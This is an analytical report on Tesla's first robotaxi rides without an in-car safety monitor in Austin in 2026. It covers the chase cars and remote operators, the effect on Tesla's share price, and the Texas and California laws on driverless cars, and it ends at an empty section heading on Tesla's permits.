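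Caution is a good explanation for the small number of unmonitored cars, though a wish for publicity better explains how Musk described them. Elluswamy planned to increase the share of unmonitored cars, but eight weeks after the announcement it was still about one in 35. A single car on a few streets was producing very little of the data Tesla would need to justify adding more.

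## January 2026: chase cars and remote operators

In a video meant to celebrate his robotaxi ride on January 22, 2026, Tesla fan Joe Tegtmeyer mentioned in passing that a chase car was following him. He called the trip his first "unsupervised" ride, with "just me in the car," according to ArenaEV (2026). BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* quotes him as saying of the chase car, "I think they're using that for validation." His remark set off a dispute over whether Tesla had removed its safety monitors or only moved them to another car.

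### What the video shows

The same day, Electrek's *Tesla didn't remove the Robotaxi 'safety monitor'* reported that the video shows two robotaxis, each closely followed by a black Tesla. Futurism's *Guardian Angel* described two black Teslas following a single red robotaxi. Futurism relied on Electrek's report, so the difference may be a mistake.

The video doesn't show who sat in the black cars or what those people could do, and Tegtmeyer had only guessed at the purpose of one car. Electrek wrote that the cars "undoubtedly" carried safety monitors who were ready to intervene. ArenaEV then stated this as fact and wrote that a black Tesla followed each of the robotaxis. The Drive's headline called the chase cars "full of safety monitors."

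These reports are not fully independent, because The Drive and Futurism both credited Electrek and all of them described the same video. Other outlets were more careful. InsideEVs wrote that a chase car "appears" in one rider's video, and BGR noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the car was doing.

Electrek's inference is still partly reasonable. Tesla had little reason to send a car behind a robotaxi unless the people in that car had a job to do, but that job could have been filming the robotaxi or rescuing it if it got stuck. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* noted that neither Musk nor Tesla had explained the following cars. It also described a rider's 14-minute video of a complete trip and concluded that such footage alone can't show whether a ride is truly unsupervised.

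It is also unclear whether a chase car followed every unmonitored car. The video Musk shared shows the inside of a car at a red light, but not whether another car was following it. In *Elon Musk Made Tesla Fans Think Unsupervised Robotaxis Had Arrived* (2026), Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was offering these rides only with a chase car. Gizmodo asked Tesla about this but had received no answer when it published the article.

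### Musk's statement of January 28

Six days after the first rides, Musk said on Tesla's earnings call that he thought the company did not "even have a chase car or anything like that" as of "maybe yesterday or so." He added that "no one's following the car in Austin," according to MarketBeat's transcript.

The statement that Tesla stopped using chase cars around January 27 confirmed the central point of Electrek's report, that Tesla had been using them. Electrek noted that neither Musk nor Elluswamy had mentioned the chase cars when they announced the rides. The date is vague for a change that affected only a few cars. Musk also described the robotaxis as "cars with no people in them," presumably meaning no employees, since he had just told investors that customers were riding in them.

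Outsiders could hardly check the claim at the time, because the ice storm had interrupted the service and nobody had reported an unmonitored ride since the announcement. On the day of the call, Electrek wrote that Tesla seemed to have cut back or paused even the rides with chase cars. If so, Tesla may have had no chase cars on January 27 because it had few unmonitored rides for them to follow.

There is little later evidence. The rider TeslaMagz described saw no car following, which supports Musk's claim for at least one ride. In April, Electrek's *Tesla seems to say Robotaxi launch will be pushed back* (2026) claimed that people outside the car were often supervising the "unsupervised" rides. Jalopnik wrote that the cars "might still get tailed," and a later Electrek article about the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, repeated the January reports. None of the three articles gives a dated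 sighting from after January 28.

The lack of chase car sightings slightly supports Musk's account, since riders film their trips and can easily spot a car that follows them for miles. But as late as mid-March, only one unmonitored car was running at a time, so there were few trips to film.

### What a crew behind the car could do

A chase crew can record what the robotaxi's own cameras can't, such as how the car looks to nearby drivers and whether it is positioned properly in its lane. If the car gets stuck, a crew member can get in and drive it away. Monitors in Austin had already done this by moving to the driver's seat. After a crash, the crew can check on the passenger, talk to the police and clear the road without waiting for another employee.

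A chase car can also protect the robotaxi from drivers behind it. In five of the 17 crashes that Tesla reported for July 2025 to March 2026, another vehicle ran into the back of the robotaxi. With a chase car close behind, an inattentive driver would hit the chase car first. This makes the ride safer, but it would also make the robotaxi's crash record look better than it would without one.

Without a remote stop button, the chase car's crew could do almost nothing to prevent the robotaxi from hitting something. They could sound the horn or call Tesla's remote staff, but a call would take too long, and the staff can't take over a car at normal speed.

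With a stop button, the crew could prevent some collisions, mainly those that take several seconds to develop. Tegtmeyer was riding in a robotaxi in July 2025 when it tried to cross a railroad as a locomotive approached, and the monitor had to stop it, according to Fortune. A crew behind the car might have seen the crossing signals over the robotaxi's roof and stopped it in time.

An observer also had several seconds to react when the robotaxi drove in an oncoming lane on launch day. But a stop command would have left it stopped in that lane, and nobody in a chase car could have steered it out.

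A stop button helps much less when the danger is sudden, because of the delay, or when the crew can't see it. The robotaxi would probably have blocked a following crew's view of the metal chain that one robotaxi hit in September 2025. A traffic light can also separate the two cars, leaving the robotaxi to cross an intersection alone.

The chase car's driver has to drive as well as watch. A commenter on Electrek's article pointed out that a lone driver would be supervising two cars at once. The commenter also assumed that the chase car was using FSD, in which case both cars might make the same mistake at the same time. Tesla has not disclosed how many people rode in each chase car, whether they drove it by hand, or whether they had a stop button.

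### A moved monitor or a normal test

Electrek accused Tesla of having "simply moved" the monitor to a car following behind. That is fair as a description of staffing, because at least some of the first rides still needed a Tesla employee on the road, plus a second car. Electrek was also right that a company can't run a large taxi service this way.

Electrek's charge is misleading about safety, though. A crew in a chase car had a worse view than a monitor in the passenger seat, and may not have had a stop button. So even with the chase cars, Tesla relied more on its software on January 22 than it had the day before. The change was a bigger technical step than Electrek suggested, and riskier for the passenger.

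Tesla's supporters could reply that chase cars are a normal part of testing. Electrek accepted that the arrangement was "certainly" temporary but objected to how Musk presented it. Waymo also took an intermediate step in 2017, when it put an employee in the back seat of its first driverless minivans, who could watch the ride but not reach the pedals.

Waymo's early tests are a fairer comparison for Tesla's first days without safety monitors than Waymo's established service. Electrek and SlashGear both contrasted Tesla with the established service, which runs without chase cars but had already driven tens of millions of miles without drivers, or more than 100 million by Electrek's figure.

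The testing explanation also has a problem, because Tesla used the chase cars with passengers only briefly. Three cars driving 150 miles a day for three days would cover only 1,350 miles. Tesla could learn from that whether pickups worked and whether riders knew what to do, but not whether the cars were safe without a chase car. Tesla may have learned more from its tests with empty cars in December, but Musk did not say whether chase cars had followed those too.

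The Drive expected the chase cars to stay as long as FSD sometimes needed human help. It attributed Tesla's greater confidence to a recent software feature. After certain errors, earlier versions of FSD immediately handed control to the driver, which is useless in a car without one. The new version keeps trying to recover by itself. Alex Roy, who had just traveled from Los Angeles to New York in a Tesla without a human taking over, told The Drive that the feature had activated twice and worked both times. Two successes are encouraging but too few to show how often the feature fails.

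Electrek also compared the January rides to a publicity event in June 2025, when a new Model Y drove itself 15 miles from Tesla's Austin factory to a customer's home. Seven months later, Tesla had not repeated that delivery. The comparison looked reasonable in late January, when nobody could find an unmonitored car, but Tesla continued the rides and expanded their service area in March.

The Drive acknowledged that Musk's announcement was literally true, because he wrote only that there was no monitor "in the car." But Tesla's official account called the rides "full unsupervised," according to SlashGear. Tesla would have avoided much of the dispute if it had mentioned the chase cars and explained their purpose.

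### What Tesla's remote operators may do

Tesla also had remote operators who could help a robotaxi whether or not a chase car was following it. The best account of their work comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey. On February 3, 2026, he sent 14 questions to seven companies that operate automated vehicles. His office published their replies with its own findings on March 31 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

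Tesla replied on March 26 with a letter listing the steps an operator can take, starting with the mildest. The operator can talk to the rider, advise the car, change its route or destination, restart its systems, and nudge it a short distance forward or backward. If all of that fails, the operator may drive the car directly.

Tesla described direct remote driving as a rare last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for police, firefighters or a Tesla employee to reach it. The operator can take control at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph. But elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct driving can begin only when the car is stationary. Under either description, an operator can't take over to prevent a collision at normal speed. The car must also check its own condition and the quality of the connection before it accepts commands.

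The speed limit reduces the harm an operator can do, because a car at 10 mph has one ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. The limit doesn't prevent crashes, though. The two Austin robotaxis that crashed under remote driving were going 8 and 9 mph.

Remote operators can move a stranded car, which is one of the jobs a chase crew can do. If Tesla did stop using chase cars in late January, it could still recover most stuck robotaxis without sending anyone. An operator in Palo Alto, California, could in principle do this, since Tesla's staff there back up the operators in Austin.

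Tesla wrote in the introduction to its letter that remote operators "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety," but in its first answer that the software can drive safely without them in both common and uncommon situations. Both statements can be true if the car can always protect itself while it waits for help.

Interiano wrote for the truck company Aurora that a missing reply from remote staff should not affect safety, because the truck would carry out a safe maneuver such as leaving the freeway. Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over if they lose their connection. Tesla did not describe what its robotaxis do in either case.

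### Waymo's policy of advice only

In a letter of February 17, Waymo sharply distinguished its agents' work from remote driving. The agents advise a car when it sends a request, and the software determines whether to follow the advice. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo wrote that in most cases the car resolves the issue before the agent responds.

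Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote that it had never used the tool outside training.

| | Tesla | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff help | When the car or rider asks | When the car asks | When the car asks; staff also monitor the fleet |
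| Direct driving | Last resort, up to 10 mph | None, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | None |
| Where staff work | Austin and Palo Alto | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | United States |
| Staff on duty | Not disclosed | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| How often they help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, took the same position as Waymo. It wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicted with what was happening on the road.

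The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. The car's software could have rejected the agent's answer but did not. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

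The difference between advising a car and driving it therefore matters less than Waymo suggested for whether a person can cause an error, but it matters more for what happens afterward. If a Waymo car accepts bad advice, its software still brakes for a pedestrian. Tesla's letter does not make clear whether its software can still stop the car for an obstacle while an operator is driving. In the two Austin crashes, the software did not prevent the cars from hitting a fence and a barricade.

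Waymo's account also had support from the certification company TÜV SÜD, which visited one of Waymo's remote centers for several days in 2025 and audited whether the agents were assisting the cars rather than driving them. Tesla described only internal audits, in which supervisors review a selection of sessions each week.

### How many cars per operator, and how often they help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help their vehicles. Citing trade secrets, Tesla also withheld its network delay, its rules on how many cars each operator handles, and any crashes in which remote staff had played a part. By then it had reported at least one such crash to NHTSA.

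The number of cars one remote operator can handle depends largely on how often each car needs help. If each car needs help once every T minutes and each request takes h minutes, one operator can serve at most T/h cars. With two-minute requests, that is 30 cars if each needs help once an hour, and five if each needs it every ten minutes. The real number has to be lower because requests arrive at random, and an operator with no spare time would leave some cars waiting.

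Waymo has roughly one agent on duty for every 43 cars, which suggests that each car needs little of an agent's time. Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for Austin because Tesla hasn't disclosed how many operators it has. The company had about 42 robotaxis in the city in late March, and very few of them ran without a safety monitor in the car, so it could easily have had someone watch every one of those rides from start to finish.

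Tesla's letter to a senator suggests otherwise. In it, Tesla describes operators who watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. Tesla had good reason to be accurate when describing its procedures to a senator, but it described its general policy and did not address whether anyone had watched the first unmonitored rides more closely.

### What "unsupervised" means in practice

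Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean only that no employee is in the car. The term did not rule out a chase car on January 22, and it doesn't rule out remote help. A rider who asks for help can speak to an operator, and if the car gets stuck, the operator may drive it remotely. Tesla does not say in its letter that the car must be empty when an operator drives it.

Electrek used a stricter definition, under which a car is unsupervised only if it can drive safely without a human backup ready to intervene. This is close to the engineering distinction between Level 2 and Level 4. A car with remote staff who only answer requests can still meet this definition, because it doesn't depend on them to avoid a crash. So can a car followed by a chase crew that only records the ride, but a crew with orders to stop the car before it hits something would be supervising it. Whether Tegtmeyer's ride was unsupervised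 in this sense depends on what Tesla had told the people in the black car to do.

Tesla uses "autonomous" even more loosely. It told Markey that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, but for the first seven months every car that carried passengers had a safety monitor in it.

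## January 2026: how investors reacted

Tesla's shares closed at $449.36 on January 22, 2026, up 4.2 percent, according to CBT News' *Tesla begins limited driverless Robotaxi service in Austin*. Asianet Newsable called the day the stock's best in two months. Musk announced the unmonitored rides during trading hours, and the shares then climbed to a gain of as much as 4 percent for the day by 2:30 p.m. in New York, Bloomberg reported. Uber and Lyft, which stand to lose riders to robotaxis, fell more than 3 percent before recovering part of the loss.

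Tesla's stock rose by about $18 a share. In October 2024, The National (2024) reported a share price of $217.80 and a market value of $682.47 billion, which implies 3.13 billion shares. On that count, Tesla gained about $57 billion in market value in a day and ended it worth about $1.4 trillion. Both figures are probably a little low, because Tesla pays employees partly in new shares, which add to the share count.

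### How much of the rise came from the robotaxis

Most stocks rose that day. The S&P 500 gained 0.5 percent and the Nasdaq 0.9 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/22/2026* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends up as investors buoyed by tariff relief, upbeat data* (2026) attributed the gains to strong economic data and to President Trump dropping his threat of tariffs on European allies.

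Musk also gave investors other news at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said he hoped European regulators would approve FSD (Supervised) the next month, with China on a similar schedule, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Expects Europe, China to Approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving System Soon* (2026). He also expected to sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. The technology analyst Gene Munster (2026) had not expected the approvals until 2027 and thought they could be "a big win." He wrote that Tesla's shares had gained 1 percent on Musk's remarks and were up 1.5 percent overall.

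Munster did not mention the robotaxi rides, so he was probably writing before Musk announced them. If so, at most 2.7 percentage points of the 4.2 percent gain came after the announcement. The Nasdaq was up 1 percent when he wrote and 0.9 percent at the close, so the wider market doesn't explain the later rise.

Another way to estimate the effect is to subtract what the other news would have done. Tesla's shares tend to swing more than the market. Assuming they move twice as much as the S&P 500, the market accounts for 1 point, and Munster's estimate for Davos takes away another:

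4.2 − (2 × 0.5) − 1.0 = 2.2 points.

The two methods give rough estimates of $30 billion to $36 billion for the effect of the robotaxi announcement, or between half and two-thirds of the day's gain. Tesla's shares had risen as much in one day only two months earlier, so they could have risen this much without the announcement. Stronger evidence of an effect is that Tesla's shares climbed after Musk's post while Uber and Lyft fell in a rising market. Tariff relief and robot sales don't explain why investors would sell shares in ride-hailing companies. Waymo's new paid service in Miami might explain those sales, but it doesn't explain Tesla's rise.

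Investors had reacted the same way in December, when Tesla began testing empty cars in Austin. Molla reported in *Tesla jumps while Uber and Lyft dive* that they saw the tests as concrete progress toward autonomy. Tesla's share price therefore probably included some of the value of unmonitored rides before January 22, and that day's gain measures only what investors had not already expected.

### From the chase cars to the January 28 results

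Electrek reported the same day that chase cars were following the robotaxis, and ArenaEV's *Tesla stock jumps on "Driverless" claims, but video reveals a different story* covered both that report and the rise in Tesla's share price. If investors had bought Tesla because they thought nobody was following the robotaxis, the shares should have fallen when they learned about the chase cars.

There is little sign that investors reacted to reports of chase cars following the robotaxis. Kharkov's *Tesla stock jumps 5% after removing safety drivers from some robotaxis* gave a price of $453.01 on January 23, 0.8 percent above the previous day's close. The 5 percent gain in the title appears to include the rise on January 22. Investors may have regarded the chase cars as temporary, or they may not have seen the reports, which appeared mostly on car and technology sites.

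The claim about China was challenged sooner. By January 24, a Chinese government source had told state media that reports of rapid approval were "not true," according to *Tesla China FSD Timeline Gets Pushback After Musk Davos Comments* (Bhattacharya, 2026). Part of the January 22 gain may therefore have been a response to a forecast that was disputed within two days.

On January 28 Tesla reported fourth-quarter revenue of $24.9 billion, down 3 percent from a year earlier but slightly above forecasts. Mathews reported that the shares rose about 1.8 percent in after-hours trading. Musk confirmed on that evening's call that Tesla had been using chase cars, but investors had a lot of other news to consider. Tesla was ending production of the Model S and Model X and investing $2 billion in Musk's AI company, xAI. It planned to spend more than $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, up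 from just under $9 billion in 2025, according to MarketBeat's transcript. Musk forecast fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States by year-end, if regulators agreed. After-hours trading is also thin, so the 1.8 percent rise is weak evidence of how most investors judged any of this news.

Electrek (2026) argued that Musk timed the robotaxi announcement for the days before the earnings report because the shares "needed a boost" after another year of falling car sales. The gain shows that the announcement benefited Tesla's shareholders, but not that Tesla chose the date to raise the share price.

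### Why a few cars could move billions of dollars

At the January 22 price, investors were paying roughly 300 times Tesla's earnings over the previous year, which were about $1.50 a share. MarketBeat lists earnings of $0.50 a share for the last quarter of 2025, excluding some costs, such as stock-based pay. If Tesla earned that much every quarter, the price would still be about 225 times annual earnings.

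If investors valued Tesla as an ordinary carmaker, at perhaps 10 times earnings, its earnings of $1.50 a share would support a share price of $15. Nearly all of the other $434 depended on profits that Tesla had yet to make. Car sales were not an obvious source of those profits, since analysts in October 2025 expected Tesla's annual sales to fall for a second year, to 1.656 million cars (Sherwood News, 2025). Investors were also counting on energy storage and humanoid robots, so the $434 was not the value of the robotaxis alone.

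A simple model shows how a few cars can matter when so much of the price depends on the future. Suppose a successful robotaxi business would be worth R, investors give it a probability p of succeeding, and the rest of Tesla is worth C. The company's value is then

V = C + pR.

If a successful robotaxi business would add $2 trillion to Tesla's value, each percentage point in investors' estimate of the probability of success is worth $20 billion. A gain of $30 billion to $36 billion then requires that estimate to rise by less than two points, for instance from 40 percent to just under 42. That is a modest response to the first passenger rides without a monitor, even though only a handful of cars offered them. The $2 trillion is an assumption, and a smaller figure would require a larger rise in the estimate.

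The rides contributed little to Tesla's finances. Tesla CFO Vaibhav Taneja told investors on January 28 that the robotaxis' revenue and cost per mile were "not meaningful to discuss at the moment."

### The analysts' case for and against

Tasha Keeney of ARK Invest, which owns Tesla shares, said after the announcement that the debate had moved from whether robotaxis could work to how many Tesla could put on the road. Asianet Newsable reported that she expected the cost of a ride to fall because Tesla builds its own cars and each robotaxi could spend much more of the day carrying people. Morgan Stanley was more cautious about feasibility and called the removal of the monitors a pivotal test of Tesla's camera-only approach. Dan Ives of Wedbush had predicted in December that Tesla would take about 70 percent of the global autonomous market over the next decade.

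Morningstar's September 2026 analysis, *Tesla*, assumes that Tesla's robotaxi rides will eventually cost about 25 percent less than rides with a human driver. If a human-driven ride costs $2 a mile, for example, Tesla would charge $1.50. Musk predicted in 2024 that the Cybercab would cost 20 cents a mile to operate, which would leave $1.30 a mile. A car that drove 50,000 paid miles a year would then earn $65,000 before other expenses, and a million such cars would earn $65 billion.

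Every number in that calculation is a forecast or an assumption. The 20 cents is Musk's own estimate, and competition from Waymo could push fares well below $1.50. Keeney also treated feasibility as settled too soon, since Tesla was still running only one unmonitored car at a time in mid-March.

A sceptical Wells Fargo research note in September pointed to early operational and execution problems in the Austin service, according to Financial News' *Tesla Shares Plunge After Cybercab Event; NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). Such problems are directly relevant to Keeney's argument about cost, because a robotaxi that takes a poor route or keeps riders waiting completes fewer paid trips a day, so each trip must cover more of the cost of the car.

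Morningstar took a position between the two. It estimated Tesla's fair value at $450 a share, almost exactly the closing price on January 22, but rated the uncertainty of that estimate "very high." The estimate already included a large and profitable robotaxi business, without which the shares would have looked overpriced.

### What Musk's pay award requires

The pay award that Tesla shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes a goal of one million robotaxis in commercial operation. The award is divided into 12 blocks of shares. To earn each block, Musk must meet an operational goal and Tesla must reach a target market value. The first target is $2 trillion, and Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion on January 22.

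In 2019, Musk predicted a million robotaxis for the following year, the same number as the award's goal. Trackers counted about 200 in February 2026, so Tesla would have to double the fleet more than 12 times to reach a million. Musk could earn much of the award without reaching that number, because other operational goals, such as car deliveries and profits, can also count toward it.

A handful of unmonitored cars did almost nothing to meet the robotaxi goal, but the announcement raised Tesla's share price, which moved the company slightly closer to the first market-value target. Taneja said in January that Tesla had begun to record an expense for one operational goal it now considered likely to be met, but he did not say which.

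### Whether investors still reward robotaxi news

Tesla's shares have both risen and fallen on robotaxi news:

| Date | News | Tesla's shares |
|---|---|---|
| October 11, 2024 | First trading day after Tesla unveiled the Cybercab | Down 8.8 percent to $217.80 |
| January 22, 2026 | First passenger rides without a monitor | Up 4.2 percent to $449.36 |
| April 2026 | Higher spending plans and lower robotaxi expectations | Down 3.7 percent to $373.54 |
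| September 3, 2026 | Hours before the Cybercab launch event | Up about 5 percent |
| September 4, 2026 | First trading day after the event | Down 5.9 percent to $354.08 |

Barchart (2026) reported that in April Musk raised planned spending for the year to $25 billion and said the unsupervised software still needed major architectural improvements before robotaxis could reach a material scale. It is unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

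The September figures come mainly from Financial News and Nemo's *Tesla Finally Launched Its Robotaxi, so Why Did the Stock Drop 6%?* (2026). The shares ended the two days about 1 percent lower. The S&P 500 lost only 0.4 percent on September 4, according to finanzen.at's *Why Did Tesla Stock Fall Today?* (2026), so the wider market doesn't explain Tesla's fall that day.

Tesla invited only a small audience to the September event, did not stream it and gave no production timeline or target cost. Musk did not speak. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets kept their buy rating but complained that Tesla had not answered questions about price, production and regulatory approval. Morningstar thought some investors were taking profits after the previous day's gain. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) dates a federal audit of the Cybercab's safety certification to the day of the event, and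 the audit may also have contributed to the selling.

Tesla's shares rose in January on a change to the service. In September they rose before the event and fell once investors had seen it. They also fell in 2024 after Tesla showed a prototype. Investors may have become harder to impress with presentations, but there are too few cases to establish a pattern, and other news came out around the same time in each one.

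The October 2026 results are a less direct test. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reported flat revenue of $28.05 billion and a 56 percent fall in operating income. Net profit fell 43 percent to $787 million. n-tv's *Tesla bricht der Gewinn drastisch weg* (2026) nonetheless described Wall Street as satisfied, and *Tesla's Profit Fell 43% and the Stock Held Up. Here's Why* (Jadeja, 2026) reported that investors "barely flinched." The German report *Roboter statt Autos* (2026), however, noted that the shares gave up the previous day's gain after the results. All three accounts can be accurate if that gain was small.

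A 43 percent fall in profits would normally do more damage to the share price of a carmaker valued on current profits, so investors were evidently still paying for Tesla's future businesses. Musk's talk of robotaxis on the October call did not necessarily support the price, because Tesla's adjusted earnings of $0.48 a share also beat analysts' estimates, which can keep shares steady.

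## 2017 to 2026: what Texas and California law required

Tesla did not need government approval to take the safety monitors out of its Austin cars on January 22, 2026. Texas had allowed cars without drivers since 2017, and the only state permit Tesla needed was the kind Uber and Lyft hold for selling rides through an app. To sell the same rides in San Francisco, Tesla would have needed two more permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and another from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

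### No federal approval in advance

In the United States, the federal government regulates how companies build cars, and the states regulate who may drive them. NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and air bags, but it does not approve new models before they go on sale. The manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the standards, and NHTSA can check afterward.

None of these standards tests how well software drives. The Model Y has the steering wheel and pedals that the standards assume, and Tesla had long since certified it as an ordinary car, so Tesla needed no new federal certification to run one with nobody at the wheel. Tesla also self-certified the Cybercab, and federal regulators did not start investigating whether that car complied until public rides were beginning, according to CultureMap Austin's *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free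 taxis in Austin* (2026).

Whether anyone checks the software before it carries passengers therefore depends on the state.

### The 2017 Texas law

Texas Senate Bill 2205, *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, explicitly allowed automated cars to drive on public roads with or without anyone inside, starting on September 1, 2017. Each car had to meet federal standards, be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a data recorder, be titled and registered in Texas, and have the same liability insurance as any other car. Companies did not have to apply for anything, pass a test or tell the state that they had started.

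The act also barred cities and state agencies from regulating automated driving, so Austin could not limit the number of robotaxis or require a permit. The city could still collect complaints. In 2025 its public dashboard showed that residents had filed 127 reports of incidents involving the cars since 2023, according to the Austin Monitor.

Texas's permission covered only software that could do all the driving and handle its own failures "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator." The state left each company to judge whether its software met that description.

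Tesla had relied on this permission in the 2017 act since June 2025, when it launched the rides with the driver's seat empty. The act counted a person as the operator only if they were in the car and controlled the entire driving task. A monitor with a stop button did not control the entire task, so removing the monitor made no legal difference under the act.

### Senate Bill 2807

In May 2025 Texas lawmakers passed a second law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*. It keeps the general permission for automated cars but requires companies to get an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The applicant lists each car's identification number, year, make and model, and the applicant or the manufacturer signs a statement that every car:

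- can obey Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law and safety standards;
- can reach a minimal risk condition, such as stopping on the shoulder, if the system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
- carries the required insurance.

The applicant must also certify that it has given the state police agency, the Department of Public Safety, a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach the company's support staff, tow the car and tell whether the software is driving.

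TxDMV must approve any complete application. An authorization costs nothing and does not expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Each day of operating without one is a separate misdemeanor.

The federal item on the list adds less assurance than it seems to, because manufacturers certify their own cars to NHTSA, and a company that signs the Texas statement may only be repeating its own federal certification.

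Dallas urged TxDMV to also require crash histories. Austin wanted companies to report their routes, collisions and fleet sizes to cities, display an identifying sticker on each car and provide a 24-hour emergency contact. TxDMV rejected all of these requests in *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) because the legislature had not given it the authority. It accepted one suggestion from Austin by clarifying that a company must report each car it adds, so the public can now see how many cars Tesla has registered.

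The department also refused Austin's request that applicants disclose their cars' SAE level. But Senate Bill 2807 defines an automated vehicle as one that can operate at Level 4 or 5. By putting a Model Y on its list, Tesla in effect told Texas that, within set limits, the car could do all the driving and handle its own failures.

Austin also asked about remote driving. TxDMV answered that a remote operator is not a "human driver" because the law defines that term as a person in the vehicle. Having a remote operator ready to drive an automated car therefore doesn't exempt a company from needing the authorization.

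### What Tesla needed on January 22 and after May 28

Senate Bill 2807 took effect on September 1, 2025, but under its final provisions nobody had to comply with the new driving rules until 90 days after the state's detailed regulations took effect. The regulations took effect on February 27, 2026, so authorization became compulsory on May 28. Engadget's *Texas will require permits for self-driving cars starting in September* incorrectly reported that driverless cars would need a permit from September 1, 2025.

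The new Texas law did not require Tesla to move its monitors to the driver's seat for highway trips on September 1, 2025. The law took effect that day, but its requirements for driverless cars were still almost nine months away. This delay weakens Electrek's suggestion that the move was linked to the law, though Tesla may have wanted to look cautious that day.

The ride-hailing part of the bill had no such delay. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 2402. Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies* has required a company that sells prearranged rides in automated cars through an app to hold a state ride-hailing permit since September 1, 2025. Tesla Robotaxi LLC already had one by early August, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025). *Tesla secures rideshare licence in Texas for robotaxi service* (Gullapalli, 2025) gave the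 permit's expiry date as August 6, 2026, so Tesla had to renew it to keep selling rides after that.

| Requirement in Texas | On January 22, 2026 | From May 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing permit | Yes | Yes |
| Title, registration, insurance and data recorder | Yes | Yes |
| Software capable of obeying traffic law | Yes, with no statement to the state | Yes, with a signed statement |
| Plan for emergency crews | No | Yes |
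| TxDMV authorization | No | Yes |
| Test miles, crash history or a driving test | No | No |

The January column is based on the assumption that the 2017 conditions stayed in force until the new ones applied. Senate Bill 2807 is not explicit about this, but otherwise Texas would have had no conditions for nine months, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

Tesla had to do little to meet the May deadline. It had written a guide for police and fire crews the previous August, and TxDMV (2026) had announced its application system five weeks in advance. Tesla got approval for its 42 cars on the day the requirement took effect, according to the Miami Herald.

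The ride-hailing chapter of Texas law normally requires cars to have four doors, but Senate Bill 2807 exempts automated ones, such as the two-door Cybercab.

### How Texas can suspend an operator

TxDMV can immediately suspend a company's authorization if the company fails to report a material change within 30 days or to answer a request for an updated document within five days. When Dallas asked for strong powers against unsafe operators, the department pointed to this power and noted that it could request documents if it suspected a safety problem. But the documents are the company's own statements. If the company signs them again and returns them on time, the department can't use this power, even if the cars are driving badly.

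Suspending a company because of how its cars drive takes longer. TxDMV must first determine that a car is in an unsafe condition and endangers the public, meaning that it has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The department then sends the company its evidence and gives it a "reasonable period" to fix the problem. The company keeps its authorization if it certifies within that period that it has fixed the problem and explains how.

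Otherwise the department issues a decision, which becomes final on the 11th day if the company does not object, or within about 20 days if it asks for a review. The suspension starts only when the decision is final. The company can still demand a hearing, and if the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

Anyone has been able to file a safety complaint online since the rules took effect, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department has warned that it is unlikely to act unless a serious injury has occurred or is likely. Neither of the two injuries in Tesla's 17 reported crashes from July 2025 to March 2026 was serious, so TxDMV would have had to argue that a serious injury was likely.

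Police have simpler powers. They can ticket a driverless car for a traffic violation, and the ticket goes to the company.

### California's two agencies

In Texas an automated car may drive as long as it meets certain conditions, but California requires a company to get a DMV permit before deploying one on public roads, as the California DMV (2025) restated in its draft rules.

The DMV issues three permits, which a company earns in order:

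1. With a drivered testing permit, the company can test its cars with a trained employee in the driver's seat.
2. With a driverless testing permit, it can test them with nobody at the wheel.
3. With a deployment permit, it can offer them for public use.

California's first stage required a person in the driver's seat, which the state's DMV defines as a position from which a person can do the driving. Tesla therefore could not have used its usual Austin arrangement, with the monitor in the passenger seat.

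The California Public Utilities Commission regulates companies that carry passengers for money. Its ordinary charter-party permit covers cars with human drivers, and a company needs a further permit to carry the public in autonomous cars. Under decisions the commission made in 2018 and 2020, a company that is still testing can offer only free rides. It can charge fares once it has deployment permits from both the commission and the state Department of Motor Vehicles.

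The second approval can take months, as it did for Waymo's latest expansion. The DMV approved a much larger area on November 21, 2025, and Waymo attached that approval to its filing with the commission. The commission approved the expansion on August 14, 2026, almost nine months after the DMV, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Waymo's own preparation may account for some of the gap. The company had told CBS News that it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, but it was still getting ready in mid-August.

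### Tesla's permits and its Bay Area service

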